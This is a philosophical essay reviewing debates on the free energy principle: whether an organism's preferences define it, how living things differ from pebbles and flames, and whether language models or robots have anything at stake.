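Foresight also lets an organism predict outcomes but doesn't determine which ones it avoids. A hunger striker foresees his death and still refuses food, and we don't know what a salmon would do if it knew it would die upstream. If it turned back, that would be because its model already gave dying a low probability, which is the preference the argument was supposed to explain.

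### How much the principle covers

Colombo and Wright's *First principles in the life sciences* reconstructs the argument for the free energy principle step by step. The argument begins with a system that acts on its surroundings and stays away from thermodynamic equilibrium. Such a system preserves its physical integrity by keeping its "characteristic" variables within homeostatic bounds, the limits that its regulation maintains. The next premise, which leads to free energy, equates this with keeping the entropy of the system's sensory states low. Colombo and Wright describe this premise as a stipulation. The frozen mammoth is a counterexample to the claim that low entropy implies regulation, since the states at its surface have low entropy and it is not regulating anything.

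They also had difficulty with the direction of the argument. An early version of their paper stated that any system that resists disintegration must minimise its free energy. In a footnote, they reported a reviewer's suggestion that minimising free energy might be sufficient for low entropy but not necessary, which would make the argument invalid. They later reversed the principle, stating that any system that minimises its free energy resists disintegration.

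If everything that lasts must minimise free energy, then everything that lasts has preferences in this sense, so having preferences does not show that something is alive. If, instead, minimising free energy is enough to make a system last, then an organism whose expectations come true should be safe, but the people breathing carbon monoxide in the garage were not. To rule out such cases, we would have to assume that an organism already expects, and can sense, whatever it needs.

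Colombo and Wright found at least three versions of the free energy principle's scope. In some papers it concerns brains, in others all living things from single cells to ecosystems, and in others any complex adaptive system, including social networks and artefacts. They argue that it conflicts with two established approaches in biology. Organicists explain life by studying whole organisms and doubt that concepts borrowed from physics are suitable for this. Mechanists explain a process by showing how its parts work together, which a general principle about free energy does not do. Colombo and Wright recommend pursuing the principle alongside these approaches, because each suits different aims. That position is sensible, but it probably leaves the question of what a particular species needs to biologists who study that species.

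### The pebble

A pebble on a beach keeps roughly the same mass, shape and hardness for years, so its characteristic states are at least as stable as an animal's. Van Es and Kirchhoff show that we can also give it a Markov blanket by counting the molecules at its surface as sensory states, the ones next to them as active states, and the rest as internal states. On Friston's argument, the pebble will then appear to minimise free energy. But if a wave splits it against a rock, this isn't bad for the pebble. Tending to stay in characteristic states therefore can't be the same as having something at stake.

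Friston and Stephan anticipated the problem in 2007, when they asked how a plant differs from a stone. Their answer was that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays far from equilibrium, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff see some merit in this answer, but note that non-living systems, such as the bath with its tap running, can also be in a nonequilibrium steady state. They also reject two other ways of setting organisms apart. The first is having active states, but a pebble has these too, since it gives off heat and diverts the water around it. The second is Friston's distinction between active and inert things, based on how much their internal states vary. A single pebble varies very little, but a large enough beach, which shifts with every tide, might vary as much as a bacterium.

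Van Es and Kirchhoff propose adding two conditions from enactivism. The system must be precarious, meaning that its processes would stop without one another's support. It must also be operationally closed, meaning that each process helps sustain at least one other and depends on at least one other. Maturana and Varela's cell, whose metabolism and membrane sustain each other, meets both conditions. The processes that shape a pebble don't form such a loop. Flowing water knocks the pebble against other stones, which wear it down, but the wear doesn't help keep the water flowing.

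This standard handles the earlier cases much better than counting does. The frozen mammoth fails the test because its processes have stopped. The cat's high blood pressure, however usual, is bad for the cat because it damages the kidneys, which help regulate blood pressure. By this standard, the salmon needs oxygen but does not need to spawn, because spawning destroys its organisation. The drive to spawn, though very typical of salmon, is therefore no longer among the preferences that define the individual fish.

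But a candle flame seems to pass the test. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat. Each process depends on another, and all of them stop if one does. Van Es and Kirchhoff also describe an operationally closed network as one that generates its own boundary. Only this further condition could exclude the flame.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert separate such cases differently, by disrupting the match between a system and its surroundings. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster over the next year. Hurricanes moved to equally warm seas would be in much the same condition an hour later. But birds that had hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die if we moved them to another forest, because remembering where they hid it would no longer help them. The measure can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that detects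 food and swims away from it. The bacterium may behave this way all its life, so its usual behaviour isn't the standard. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist set the standard by choosing a viability function, though they hope it may be possible to derive one objectively.

### Putting precariousness into the mathematics

Van Es and Kirchhoff tried to express their two conditions in Friston's terms but only partly succeeded. We can treat each process in a cell as having its own Markov blanket, and the cell as having a larger one around them all. This represents a whole made of distinguishable parts, but a beach made of pebbles has the same structure. The mathematics of coupled systems describes mutual influence, but one process can support another without getting direct support back, and coupled processes may also disrupt each other.

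Precariousness was even harder to translate. A nonequilibrium steady state captures some of it, because such a system needs continual exchange with its surroundings. But at the level of the parts, the translation implies that if one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive highly surprising input and are likely to stop too, until the whole network collapses. Real organisms are often more robust. A person who loses a kidney, for example, can live for decades with the other.

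In his doctoral thesis, *Tools for Thought*, van Es (2021) called the results of this attempt "mixed" and counted precariousness among the features the mathematics fails to capture. He recommends using the free energy principle as a scientist's tool within an enactivist account of the organism. If he is right, the claim that an organism's preferences define it can still be true of its most basic needs, but the reason comes from enactivism. The organism's precarious organisation explains why it matters if it leaves its usual states, while the probabilities only describe which states those are.

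### Denying that there is a line

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel's paper on Bayesian mechanics, written with Friston and five others, takes the opposite view of the pebble. Bayesian mechanics is their name for the physics of systems that look as if they hold probabilistic beliefs about their surroundings. Ramstead and colleagues introduce the idea of an "ontological potential", a quantity that characterises what it is to be a certain kind of thing. It works like a landscape that keeps the system near its typical states, as gravity keeps a ball near the bottom of a bowl. If J(x) is the constraint that defines the system and λ is a constant, the probability of state x is

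p(x) = e^(−λJ(x))

up to a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that, apart from a constant, surprisal is just λJ(x). The quantity that defines the thing is therefore its surprisal under another name. If we worked out J from the sick cat's readings, high blood pressure would be part of what it is to be that cat. We could choose J to reflect what keeps a cat alive instead, but then we would need the same physiological knowledge as before.

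Ramstead and colleagues use "typical" both for states that are unsurprising and for states that a system is likely to reach in the long run. An animal will be dead in the long run, so these two kinds of state are very different for it.

They accept that their account covers stones, at least over suitable periods, and that even a rock has a weak kind of coherence. They say the framework cannot, in principle, distinguish living from non-living systems or conscious from unconscious ones. They also don't think we can usefully separate real cognition from dynamics that merely look cognitive. In their view, anyone who insists on such a line is bringing back the *élan vital*, the life force that the philosopher Henri Bergson proposed in 1907.

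That accusation seems unfair to van Es and Kirchhoff. They distinguish a cell from a pebble by which processes support which others, and biologists can investigate this with ordinary methods. The distinction requires no special substance or exception to the laws of physics, and neither does the difference between a clock that tells the time and a heap of clock parts.

Ramstead and colleagues are consistent, however. They acknowledge that the principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and makes no claim about what things really are. Their position makes the constitutive claim easy to defend, but only in the same way that treating survival as stability did. A pebble prefers being a pebble in the same sense that a trout prefers cool water, and "prefers" no longer implies that anything could go well or badly for either.

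Friston, who co-wrote that paper, drew a distinction of his own a year or so later. He and Beni hold that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", because only some systems have models that reach far enough into the future to compare the results of different actions. The distinction is useful, but it separates planners from everything else, and a system can have something to lose without being able to plan. A bacterium whose sugar is running out has a great deal to lose, but if it can't compare possible futures, Beni and Friston would have to class it with the weather.

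## 2022 to 2026: Whether an organism has any defining states to keep

The arguments so far have assumed that an organism has a fixed set of states to keep, whether its usual states or the ones it needs. In 2022 Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer challenged that assumption, arguing that the free energy principle cannot account for the histories of living things. The probabilities of a nonequilibrium steady state are constant by definition, but what an animal can do and what it is likely to do both change as it grows, learns, falls ill and recovers.

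They call a process historical when the equation that describes it changes, or when the equation's constants or even its list of variables change. A swinging pendulum goes through a sequence of states but has no history in this sense, because one equation with two variables, angle and velocity, covers them all. Someone who learns to drive acquires a whole range of things that can go well or badly, such as parking. A description of her from the year before had no variables for these, so she has done more than enter an unusual state for a while.

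### Organisation and structure

The objection rests on a distinction that Maturana and Varela drew in their theory of autopoiesis. A system's structure is its actual components and the relations between them at a given moment. Its organisation is the more abstract set of relations that makes it a member of a class. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer give the example of Fido, a dog who was once a puppy, is now an adult and will one day be old. His structure keeps changing, but his organisation as a living thing lasts until he dies.

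A steady-state distribution describes structure, because it gives the probabilities of the values of particular variables. Friston wrote of systems that maintain their "structural and functional integrity" and took this to be a form of autopoiesis. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer reply that a crystal growing in a solution also forms by itself, holds together and lasts, yet it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that produced it. Conversely, an organism can keep its organisation while its structure changes almost completely, so we can't infer either kind of persistence from the other.

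They also doubt that an organism could regulate its organisation as it regulates its temperature, because autopoiesis is all or nothing, so there are no small deviations to correct.

Their boldest claim is that adaptivity, the ability to turn back before reaching the limits of viability, is incompatible with a steady state. An animal drifting towards danger has to alter how its states are changing, and they take this to mean that the old probabilities no longer hold. This seems too strong as a general claim. Sweating changes how fast a person loses heat, but it does so in much the same way every hot afternoon, so a modeller could include it among the variables and find a stable pattern. The argument works much better for changes that don't recur, such as learning to drive.

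Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer considered two ways to keep the steady-state assumption. One is to treat a whole life as a single long steady state that contains many shorter ones, similar to a suggestion by Andy Clark about life cycles. Switches between the shorter states would then also have to happen with constant frequency, which would make everything a person does statistically routine. The other is to give each period of life its own steady state and drop the overall one. This is more plausible, but it doesn't explain what happens between the periods, how long a transition lasts or what makes it go well, since nothing guarantees that free energy will fall during it. They compare this to trying to deduce the shape of the Earth from a theory that assumes it is flat, on the grounds that flatness is sometimes a good approximation.

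They do not claim to have proved that the two theories can never be reconciled, and they accept that Friston's methods can be useful for analysing particular data.

### Membranes, habits and genes

Nave made the most detailed case against defining states, first in her 2022 thesis and then in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). According to Penguin Random House's summary, the book argues against the idea that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. She thinks this idea starts from a mistaken view of organisms. The notes to an interview with her on MIT Learn (2026) describe organisms as inherently unstable as well as complex.

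Some of Nave's evidence concerns the material organisms are made of. Friston had contrasted the cell with a candle flame, which he thought could not have a Markov blanket because its gas streams away. Nave finds the cell an odd choice, since cells are always replacing their membranes. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which lives as single cells for part of its life, renews its entire membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes, so it would become a new thing at least six times an hour if its boundary had to consist of the same molecules. Many proteins inside a mammalian cell last about two days.

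Nave anticipates the easy reply that the variables in the model need not be molecules. They could be the sugar concentrations inside and outside the cell and the state of the channels between them, which remain the same variables whichever molecules are present. The slime mould therefore doesn't refute Friston by itself, but it does show that someone has to decide what the lasting parts of an organism are before drawing a Markov blanket around them, so the blanket can't be what picks the organism out.

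Other evidence concerns behaviour. Nave cites research showing that people's locations over three months could be predicted from mobile phone records with 93 per cent accuracy, as the free energy principle would lead us to expect. But one of those people may afterwards move to another city and never return. If survival means keeping the same distribution over states, that move would be a kind of death. Bodies can change just as drastically. About 500 species of fish can change sex, and some grasshoppers turn into swarming locusts, with a different shape and different habits, when crowded.

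Nave's most important example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally lives on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, it switches on a set of genes to make the enzymes that digest lactose, and settles into a new pattern of feeding. Both patterns were already available to it. Nave is more interested in how lactose became available to it as a food in the first place.

Bacteria pass one another small rings of DNA called plasmids, and one hypothesis is that *E. coli* acquired one of its three lactose genes this way. Nave asks us to imagine the first bacterium to have all three. Before the transfer, no model of that bacterium or its species would have given a high probability to digesting lactose, but afterwards the same bacterium could use lactose as a second food.

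If the old model assigns lactose digestion a probability of zero, its surprisal is infinite, so the bacterium gets the worst possible score for digesting a useful food. A modeller could avoid this by adding an "anything else" category with a small probability, like the one in the earlier table of body temperatures. But bursting or being eaten by an amoeba would also fall into that category, so they would get the same score as digesting lactose.

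### Looking for a constant higher up

A defender of the principle can say that the bacterium's behaviour changes but the rule for changing it doesn't. Nave explains this reply with the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A simple keyboard is trivial because each key always produces the same note. A computer is non-trivial because what it does next depends on its memory, but a fixed rule still governs how the memory changes and how those changes affect the output. The switch from glucose to lactose could work in this way, like a ball rolling from one valley to another in a fixed landscape.

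Maxwell Ramstead and others have looked for constancy in the species rather than the individual. Roughly the same proportion of all *E. coli* might be living on lactose at any given time, even if lactose is new to a particular cell.

Nave thinks this makes the principle too easy to defend. If theorists may switch from a day to a lifetime to the whole species until they find stable probabilities, it is hard to see what observation could count against them. Proportions in a species also reveal little about one of its members unless that member would eventually pass through all the same states. Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios pointed out in 2021 that this could take far longer than the organism lives. The distribution for human beings would have to cover nuns, shepherds and deep-sea divers, so it would hardly help anyone predict what a particular nun will do next.

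Colombo reviewed Nave's book for the BJPS Review of Books in 2025. As Nave reports it, Colombo and Palacios's earlier argument is that the flexibility of organisms rules out a single, simple steady state but not a more complicated landscape with many valleys, which Nave also tries to rule out.

She argues that the landscape itself keeps changing. When her great-grandmother was a baby, there was no chance of finding a human several miles above the Atlantic. By 1990 it was fairly ordinary. Neither the great-grandmother nor humanity settled into a fixed distribution during those years. Similarly, the landscape for *E. coli* had no valley for lactose until the gene arrived. Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman call such changes unprestatable, meaning nobody could have listed the new possibilities in advance. *What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) builds a similar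 idea into an alternative to the free energy principle, in which a biological system's disorganisation makes its unprestatable reorganisation possible.

Nave contrasts this with a pendulum. A physicist can list every angle and velocity it could have, and can redo the list for a longer string. If a stray laser vaporises the pendulum, the list no longer applies, but the pendulum no longer exists either. An outside event can move the pendulum from one listed state to another or destroy it. The new gene instead added to the bacterium's list of possible states, and could do so only because the bacterium already had the other genes needed. Similarly, bony fins allowed an early four-limbed animal to walk on land only once there was dry land within reach.

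Nave's argument does not depend on chance. She accepts that a being who could trace every interaction in the world might predict everything the bacterium will ever do, but she denies that such a being could work out the possibilities by studying the bacterium alone.

This concession is larger than it looks, because a physicist could list the possible arrangements of all the particles involved, and the bacterium would be somewhere on that list both before and after it acquired the gene. Only the description useful to a biologist changes. The argument therefore also depends on judging that it is the same bacterium throughout. Friston could deny this and say that one thing ended and another began, but he would then have to say that the bacterium ceased to exist by gaining a food supply, while losing nothing and leaving no remains. Nave has the stronger position, but it rests on how biologists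 ordinarily count organisms, which no theorem about dynamical systems could settle.

### Identity as continued rebuilding

Nave also rejects the weaker claim that an organism must always find some steady state, even if not the same one, because stability doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. Alaskan wood frogs can spend up to seven months frozen solid, and a few Japanese monks mummified themselves. Both conditions are extremely stable, but most of us would say that a bacterium feeding on lactose is doing better than either. So she needs a way to tell which states are viable, and a way to follow an organism from one to the next.

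She finds both in constraint closure, an idea that Montévil developed with the philosopher Matteo Mossio and that Mossio later expanded with Alvaro Moreno. The notes to a podcast about her work, Brain Inspired's *How Life Gets its Meaning and Intelligence*, also call it organisational closure. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being changed by it, at least in the short run. The cylinder of a steam engine, for example, makes the hot gas push a piston instead of spreading out in all directions. An enzyme channels a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged, though it decays over days.

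A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other in the set and supports at least one other. In a cell, ribosomes assemble the enzymes, some enzymes make the fats for the membrane, and the membrane holds in the materials the ribosomes use. None of these structures lasts long unless the others keep working.

This is a stricter test than operational closure, which requires only that processes support one another. The water cycle passes the looser test because evaporation, rain and rivers support one another. It fails the stricter one because rain does not build the hills that channel the rivers. The candle flame, which was a problem for van Es and Kirchhoff, fails for a similar reason. It depends on the wick to carry melted wax upwards, but it burns the wick without making more of it.

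On this account, an organism continues to exist as long as each stage of the network produces the next. No single part has to last, and the overall pattern can change too. The bacterium's old ribosomes make the enzyme that digests lactose, the enzyme releases energy, and the energy helps renew the ribosomes. The old network thus builds a new and different one. Nave disagrees here with Maturana and Varela, who held that an organism's organisation stays the same throughout its life. She also suspects that more recent enactivists still assume a recurring core of metabolic processes.

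An organism's viable states can therefore change during its life. In a pond with lactose and no glucose, the bacterium would have starved one day but could have fed the next.

Constraint closure runs into difficulty when a bacterium divides. The parent cell's network produces both daughters. If being produced this way is enough to make something the same organism, then each daughter is the parent, even though the daughters are two different bacteria. We could decide that division ends the parent's existence, but the relation of production gives no grounds for this. A pregnant woman's body supplies the materials for a fetus, and we need some additional reason to count two organisms there. Such problems aren't fatal, since they affect almost every theory of identity through change. But they suggest that constraint closure is a better test of whether something is alive than of which living thing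 it is.

If the frozen frog's metabolism really stops, nothing rebuilds its constraints during those seven months, and a biologist whom Nave quotes describes such animals as "essentially dead". Yet most people would say that the frog that thaws in spring is the one that froze in autumn. The account is consistent with this only if an organism can sometimes persist for a while just because its structure does.

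### Paths instead of steady states

Friston and his colleagues have a version of the principle that drops the steady state, set out most fully in a 2023 paper on path integrals. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, argues that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer overlooked it. Their objections apply to the state-based version, which assigns surprisal to states. The path-based version assigns it to whole trajectories. In the simplest case, where the next state depends only on the present one, the surprisal of a path from a known starting state x₀ is

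surprisal of path = −Σ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

Suppose that each week a tadpole has a 90 per cent chance of staying a tadpole, an 8 per cent chance of becoming a frog and a 2 per cent chance of dying. Frogs eventually die too, so in the only steady state of this model every animal is dead. The path-based version avoids this absurd result. Ten weeks as a tadpole followed by a change into a frog has a surprisal of 3.58 nats, lower than the 4.97 nats for ten weeks followed by death, even though both changes are permanent. This is an improvement because an organism can now expect an irreversible change and live through it.

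However, the ranking depends on the rates. In most species of frog, far more tadpoles die than grow up. If we swap the 8 per cent and the 2 per cent, dying becomes the less surprising path. An animal's most likely path may be one on which it dies, just as its usual states may not be the ones it needs. The calculation also starts with a complete list of states (tadpole, frog and death), and no path can lead to a state outside that list. Nave's argument about the lactose gene therefore applies to paths as much as to steady states.

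Bogotá puts more weight on what Friston and colleagues call Red Queen dynamics, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is. Such a system is always changing but tends towards a strange attractor, a region within which its motion never exactly repeats. Bogotá thinks this leaves room for history. It leaves more room than a fixed routine does, but the equations determine the region in advance. The weather also never repeats exactly, yet it doesn't acquire new variables the way a bacterium can acquire a gene.

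He also suggests keeping the steady state as an ideal that the organism approaches but never reaches. Someone who survives a heatwave is still not in perfect condition, and by the time her condition improves, something else will have disturbed it. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of a preference. But Friston identified an organism's preferences with the distribution its states settle into. If the states never settle, an observer can't infer the ideal from the organism's behaviour and has to get it from somewhere else.

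Bogotá draws his own answer from enactivism. He regards Markov blankets as features of a scientist's model, not things that organisms produce. In his view, a biologist should first identify the processes that make up the organism's self-sustaining network, and only then draw a blanket to represent its limits. In his example, the single-celled *Euglena*, the outer membrane would supply the sensory states and the flagella the active ones. The cell would then behave as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations, but it would actually be regulating its interactions with its surroundings, some of which are good for it and some bad.

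This division of labour is sensible, and it clears up some of the confusion about boundaries that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer complained of. But the mathematics no longer helps explain why the organism has preferences. Bogotá says that the free energy principle, used in this way, does not explain what life or cognition is. He also concedes that a lifelong steady state is a doubtful idealisation for animals that undergo metamorphosis, and recommends it mainly for very simple organisms.

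In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on a 2025 book by Michael Kirchhoff, Friston is less willing to treat his descriptions as mere approximations. He argues that a description can be exact at one scale and useless at another. An astronomer loses nothing by treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, but someone who wants to land there must know about the craters. Friston says that the activity of neurons, at a suitable scale, simply is describable as inference. One could extend his argument to Nave's bacterium and look for a scale at which its life before and after the new gene follows a single law. But the astronomer's description works because the moon keeps the same few relevant properties, and whether an organism does is the point in dispute.

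### Hohwy on changing oneself

In *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), Hohwy approaches the question of change through everyday human experience. He recommends Nave's book as a detailed counterpart to his own. He describes agents who differ enormously from one another, and says that we can explore and shape our preferences "and even our selves". He calls human beings agents of volatility because they live in, and take advantage of, surroundings that change abruptly.

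To make sense of this, Hohwy separates the self from the agent. The agent is the whole internal model, and the self is the part of it that represents the causes of experience that lie within us. Suppose a man has always thought of himself as unmusical, takes up the piano at 50 and turns out to be quite good. His playing gives him evidence for a new view of himself, and he can strengthen it by practising. In Hohwy's terms, he has changed his self by acting, while remaining the agent who acted.

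The separation is of limited help because the self is part of the model and the model is the agent, so when the pianist's self changes, the agent changes too, at least a little. Hohwy needs to explain how much a model can change and still be the same one. Otherwise, the householder who learns from a footprint will again count as a new agent. The obvious answer is that a later model is the same agent if it developed from the earlier one through the agent's own perceiving and acting. Hohwy's agent would then be very like Nave's organism, since its history would hold it together rather than a list of preferences.

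They would still disagree about what has the history. A woman with advanced dementia may have lost most of what her model once contained, including her knowledge of her own children, but her cells still rebuild themselves. Nave can still say that she is the same organism, while Hohwy would have to say that the agent has shrunk to whatever is left of the model.

Hohwy also sets a limit on what self-evidencing can justify. He asks whether a theory so focused on the self makes agents inherently selfish, and answers that ethics and value "cannot arise inherently from self-evidencing". He still finds a place for them, with a large role for democratic discussion, but they come from another source. This matters for the claim about preferences. A nurse who stays at work during a deadly epidemic risks her life for her patients. She may have excellent reasons, but an analysis of what keeps her in existence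 won't supply them.

### Does changing the preferences end the organism?

Before birth, a baby's lungs are full of fluid, and its oxygen comes through the umbilical cord. Soon after birth, lungs full of fluid would kill it. One of its most basic needs has been reversed. If a particular set of needs defined an organism, this change would end one human being and begin another, but nobody thinks it does.

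As with the caterpillar, a defender can build the change into the model. That reply is fair for birth, which comes at the same point in every human life. It doesn't work for changes that have no set time, such as picking up a gene from a plasmid or deciding at 40 to leave the farm for the city.

A better defence is to describe the needs more generally. The fetus and the newborn both need oxygen, and the bacterium needs usable energy whether it gets it from glucose or lactose. Needs like these last as long as the organism is alive, and an organism that stops meeting them dies or, at best, shuts down like the frog. They are constitutive in that sense, and Nave's argument doesn't show otherwise. She denies that an organism has a fixed form, but she too requires it to keep rebuilding itself for as long as it lives.

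The things an organism can't live without are different from what makes it that particular organism. A need general enough to last a lifetime, such as the need for oxygen, is shared by many kinds of organism, including trout and oaks, so it can't tell us which kind this is, let alone which individual. If we make the description more specific by adding a diet, a habitat or a way of breathing, we soon include things that the organism can lose or replace while it goes on living. Nave makes the same objection to defining an organism by a fixed network of processes, and it applies equally to preferences.

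Even the first of these depends partly on circumstances. A bacterium that loses its lactose gene can survive as long as there is glucose in the pond, but it will die if only lactose is left.

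## 2021 to 2026: Whether the argument applies to systems that last without effort

A bacterium in a pond with no usable sugar will die unless it finds some soon, while a pebble or a file on a disk can last without doing anything. If an organism's most basic preferences belong to it because it could not exist without meeting them, it matters whether something similar is true of things that would continue to exist whatever they did.

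The table sorts six systems by whether they must stay in certain states to persist, whether their own activity keeps them in those states, and whether their structure decays or merely pauses if that activity stops. One of the six is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which stay on a disk when nobody is running the program.

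| System | States it must stay in | What keeps it there | If its activity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | Solid and in one piece | The bonds in the rock | It has no activity to stop |
| Candle flame | Hot enough to vaporise wax | Its own heat, with a wick and wax it does not make | It goes out at once |
| Thermostat | Parts intact | The solidity of its parts | It pauses |
| Electricity control centre | Parts intact, with power if it is to run | Solid parts and repairs by engineers; its own regulation helps to secure the power | It pauses until the power returns |
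| Bacterium | Membrane intact, internal chemistry within narrow limits | Its own metabolism, fed from outside | It decays, unless it has already formed a spore |
| Language model | Weights readable | The disk, and the people who maintain and copy it | It pauses |

Everything in the table has to stay in certain states to keep existing, so that requirement doesn't exclude any of them. It helps to ask which states each one needs. A bacterium needs the internal chemistry it regulates, whereas a thermostat's existence doesn't depend on keeping the room at the set temperature.

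A language model is the clearest case of lasting without effort. Running one doesn't usually change its weights, so a copy that has answered a million questions is identical to one that has answered none. A flame is closer to a bacterium, although it lacks constraint closure, in which a system's constraints maintain one another.

### What the control centre has at stake

Nave chose Britain's electricity control centre because people associate much of what it does with living things. The engineer Guy Walker has described it as "in some respects closer to an organism than a machine". The centre manages five thousand miles of power lines. When millions of households make their morning coffee at the same time, it can call on Dinorwig power station in Snowdonia, which generates electricity by releasing water stored near the top of a mountain.

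Nave compares the centre's dependence on its own power supply to the water cycle, whose processes also depend on one another, though nobody now attributes emotions such as anger to the weather. A blackout would stop the centre without taking it apart, and she thinks no increase in its abilities would change this. Even if engineers gave it every power line in the world and the largest language model, or had it sing about its feelings for electricity, 400 kilovolts would still be a goal only for the people who use it. The bacteria on her keyboard are far less capable, but she writes that a bacterium has "something that it could, at least in principle, learn to care about".

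Nave suspects that the bacterium lacks the model of itself that it would need in order to care. She claims only that purposes have to start with an existence that depends on activity. Some philosophers treat all talk of goals as a convenient way of describing things that are useful to us. Nave answers that they will eventually have to explain why *we* have the purposes that those things serve.

That is a good argument that purposes must begin somewhere, but a weaker one that they begin with metabolism. The gods of Greek myth cannot die, yet they want sacrifices, lovers and revenge. Such beings may well be impossible, but the stories make sense, which suggests that wanting something and needing it in order to exist are different ideas. If a machine that lasts without effort ever had wants, they might be real preferences, but like the gods' wants, they wouldn't be constitutive.

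Nave's test for whether a predictive model has needs is whether it is a vital part of an unstable system that its own operations help to hold together. The test also applies to software inside a larger system. Some people with type 1 diabetes, for example, wear a pump whose software predicts their blood sugar and adjusts their insulin. The software serves a real purpose because it helps keep the patient alive, but the purpose is the patient's, and the same software running on a workbench would not be keeping anyone alive.

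### Machines that supervise themselves

Hohwy instead distinguishes self-evidencing systems by their ability to model the free energy they expect from different policies and choose between them. In the notes to his 2021 argument, he sets apart mechanical devices with a fixed repertoire of actions because a designer has already done the active inference for them. A thermostat's engineer, for example, worked out in advance what it should do when the room gets cold.

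He leaves open the case of artificial systems that run active inference themselves. He suggests that some of them may have norms of their own and so count as self-organising, but he also worries that a system that only emulates an organism may not truly supervise itself.

Hohwy's main argument derives an organism's norms from its existence. The suggestion would reverse that order, starting with the machine's norms and concluding that it is self-organising. A planning program that chooses badly has made a mistake by some standard, but the mistake doesn't threaten its existence, so its existence can't be what makes the standard its own.

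Hohwy uses "self-supervised" to mean a system that has only itself and its own exploration to rely on. Engineers use the word differently, for training a language model by hiding part of a text, having the model predict it, and measuring its error against the hidden words. Hohwy points out that the data supervise the model in this case, so in a sense the learning is still supervised. The model relies on text that people wrote and a measure of success that engineers picked.

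Friston, Ramstead and colleagues are less cautious. Their white paper extends to artificial intelligence the idea that preferences define an agent. They imagine a network of people and designed artefacts, and they want designers to learn from whole organisms as well as from brains. An engineer can give each artefact a list of outcomes to expect, and can quickly change that list. The list will describe what kind of device the artefact is in the way a job description says what kind of employee someone is.

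Friston also co-wrote *Generating meaning* (2024), with Pezzulo, Parr and others, which stresses the difference between organisms and current AI. They observe that brains and systems such as language models both have generative models, but that organisms learn theirs by acting. Organisms have to predict and control what their actions will make them sense, and much of what they control keeps them alive. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that generative AI instead learns passively from data. In their view, purposeful engagement with the world gives an organism its basic understanding and its sense that some things matter, and future AI might need to learn in the same way.

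A system can learn by acting, rather than passively, even if its interactions don't sustain a life. A language model that works as an agent, editing files and running programs, gets feedback on its actions and can use it to correct its next attempt, so it does more than passively continue a text. But deleting the wrong file doesn't endanger its weights. Acting on the world may well be necessary for understanding it, as Pezzulo and colleagues believe, but it doesn't have to give the agent anything to lose.

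### Habits that keep themselves going

Perhaps an artificial agent could have something to lose other than its body. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, start from a plan that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009 for building agents with needs and values of their own. Such an agent would produce and maintain itself under precarious conditions and steer away from threats. Engineers have found it very hard to build a machine that produces itself. In 2003, Di Paolo had already suggested the easier route of building robots that acquire habits.

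A habit can sustain itself. Someone who drinks coffee every morning strengthens the nerve pathways and routines that lead to the next morning's coffee, and if they stop for long enough, the habit fades. Kiverstein and colleagues say that habits are therefore precarious in much the same way as metabolism. An agent with habits would find situations good or bad depending on whether they helped it maintain those habits. This standard is separate from survival, since a smoking habit maintains itself while damaging the smoker.

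Suppose a robot's habit loses a tenth of its strength every day that the robot doesn't perform it. After 30 days without performing it, only about 4 per cent is left. The robot's metal body would last for years on a shelf, but the habit, like the bacterium, keeps itself going by being active and decays when it isn't.

It is less clear that the robot has anything at stake. A smoker who quits loses a habit but keeps his life, and he is usually glad. Losing all of one's habits seems a much greater loss for a person, because together they make up a way of life. But the robot's habit weakens by a tenth each day only because of a number in its program. An engineer could set that number to zero, and the habit would then last forever without practice. The robot's preference for practising is therefore stipulated too, through the rate of decay.

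Most language models in use don't have habits even in this sense, because nothing in them weakens with disuse. A model that kept training while in use might be different, since neural networks can lose old skills as they learn new ones.

Kiverstein and colleagues want to use the free energy principle to describe agents of this kind. They distinguish "mere" active inference, which one can attribute to two pendulums that come to swing in step on the same beam, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system picks actions by their expected free energy. Their main example is a simulated bacterium that finds its way towards food. Miguel Aguilera and others had argued in 2021 that the principle's mathematics fits only systems that interact symmetrically with their surroundings, whereas an agent regulates the interaction from its own side. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the mathematics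 is an idealisation, which real agents can depart from for a while. That may be enough for a useful model, but it doesn't give a robot norms of its own, because a system doesn't acquire norms by being easy to approximate.

They openly acknowledge the most serious objection, that a model of autonomy need not be autonomous. The simulated bacterium exists only in a computer and does not produce itself by exchanging matter or energy with its surroundings. Froese and Shigeru Taguchi had made this objection in 2019, arguing that a simulated agent's existence is not the result of its own doing. They also argued that some indeterminacy is necessary, because meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation. This second argument is much weaker than the first, since a random number generator would not give a program needs, and a cell with deterministic chemistry would still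 starve without food.

### Seth and his critics

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he defends the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He argues that brains predict the state of the body mainly to regulate it. The work of staying alive goes on at every level, so each neuron also has to maintain itself, and some may fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. Seth therefore thinks we can't separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as we can separate a program from the computer that runs it. Living things also make themselves, which factories and computers don't do. He concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though it wouldn't have to be made of carbon compounds.

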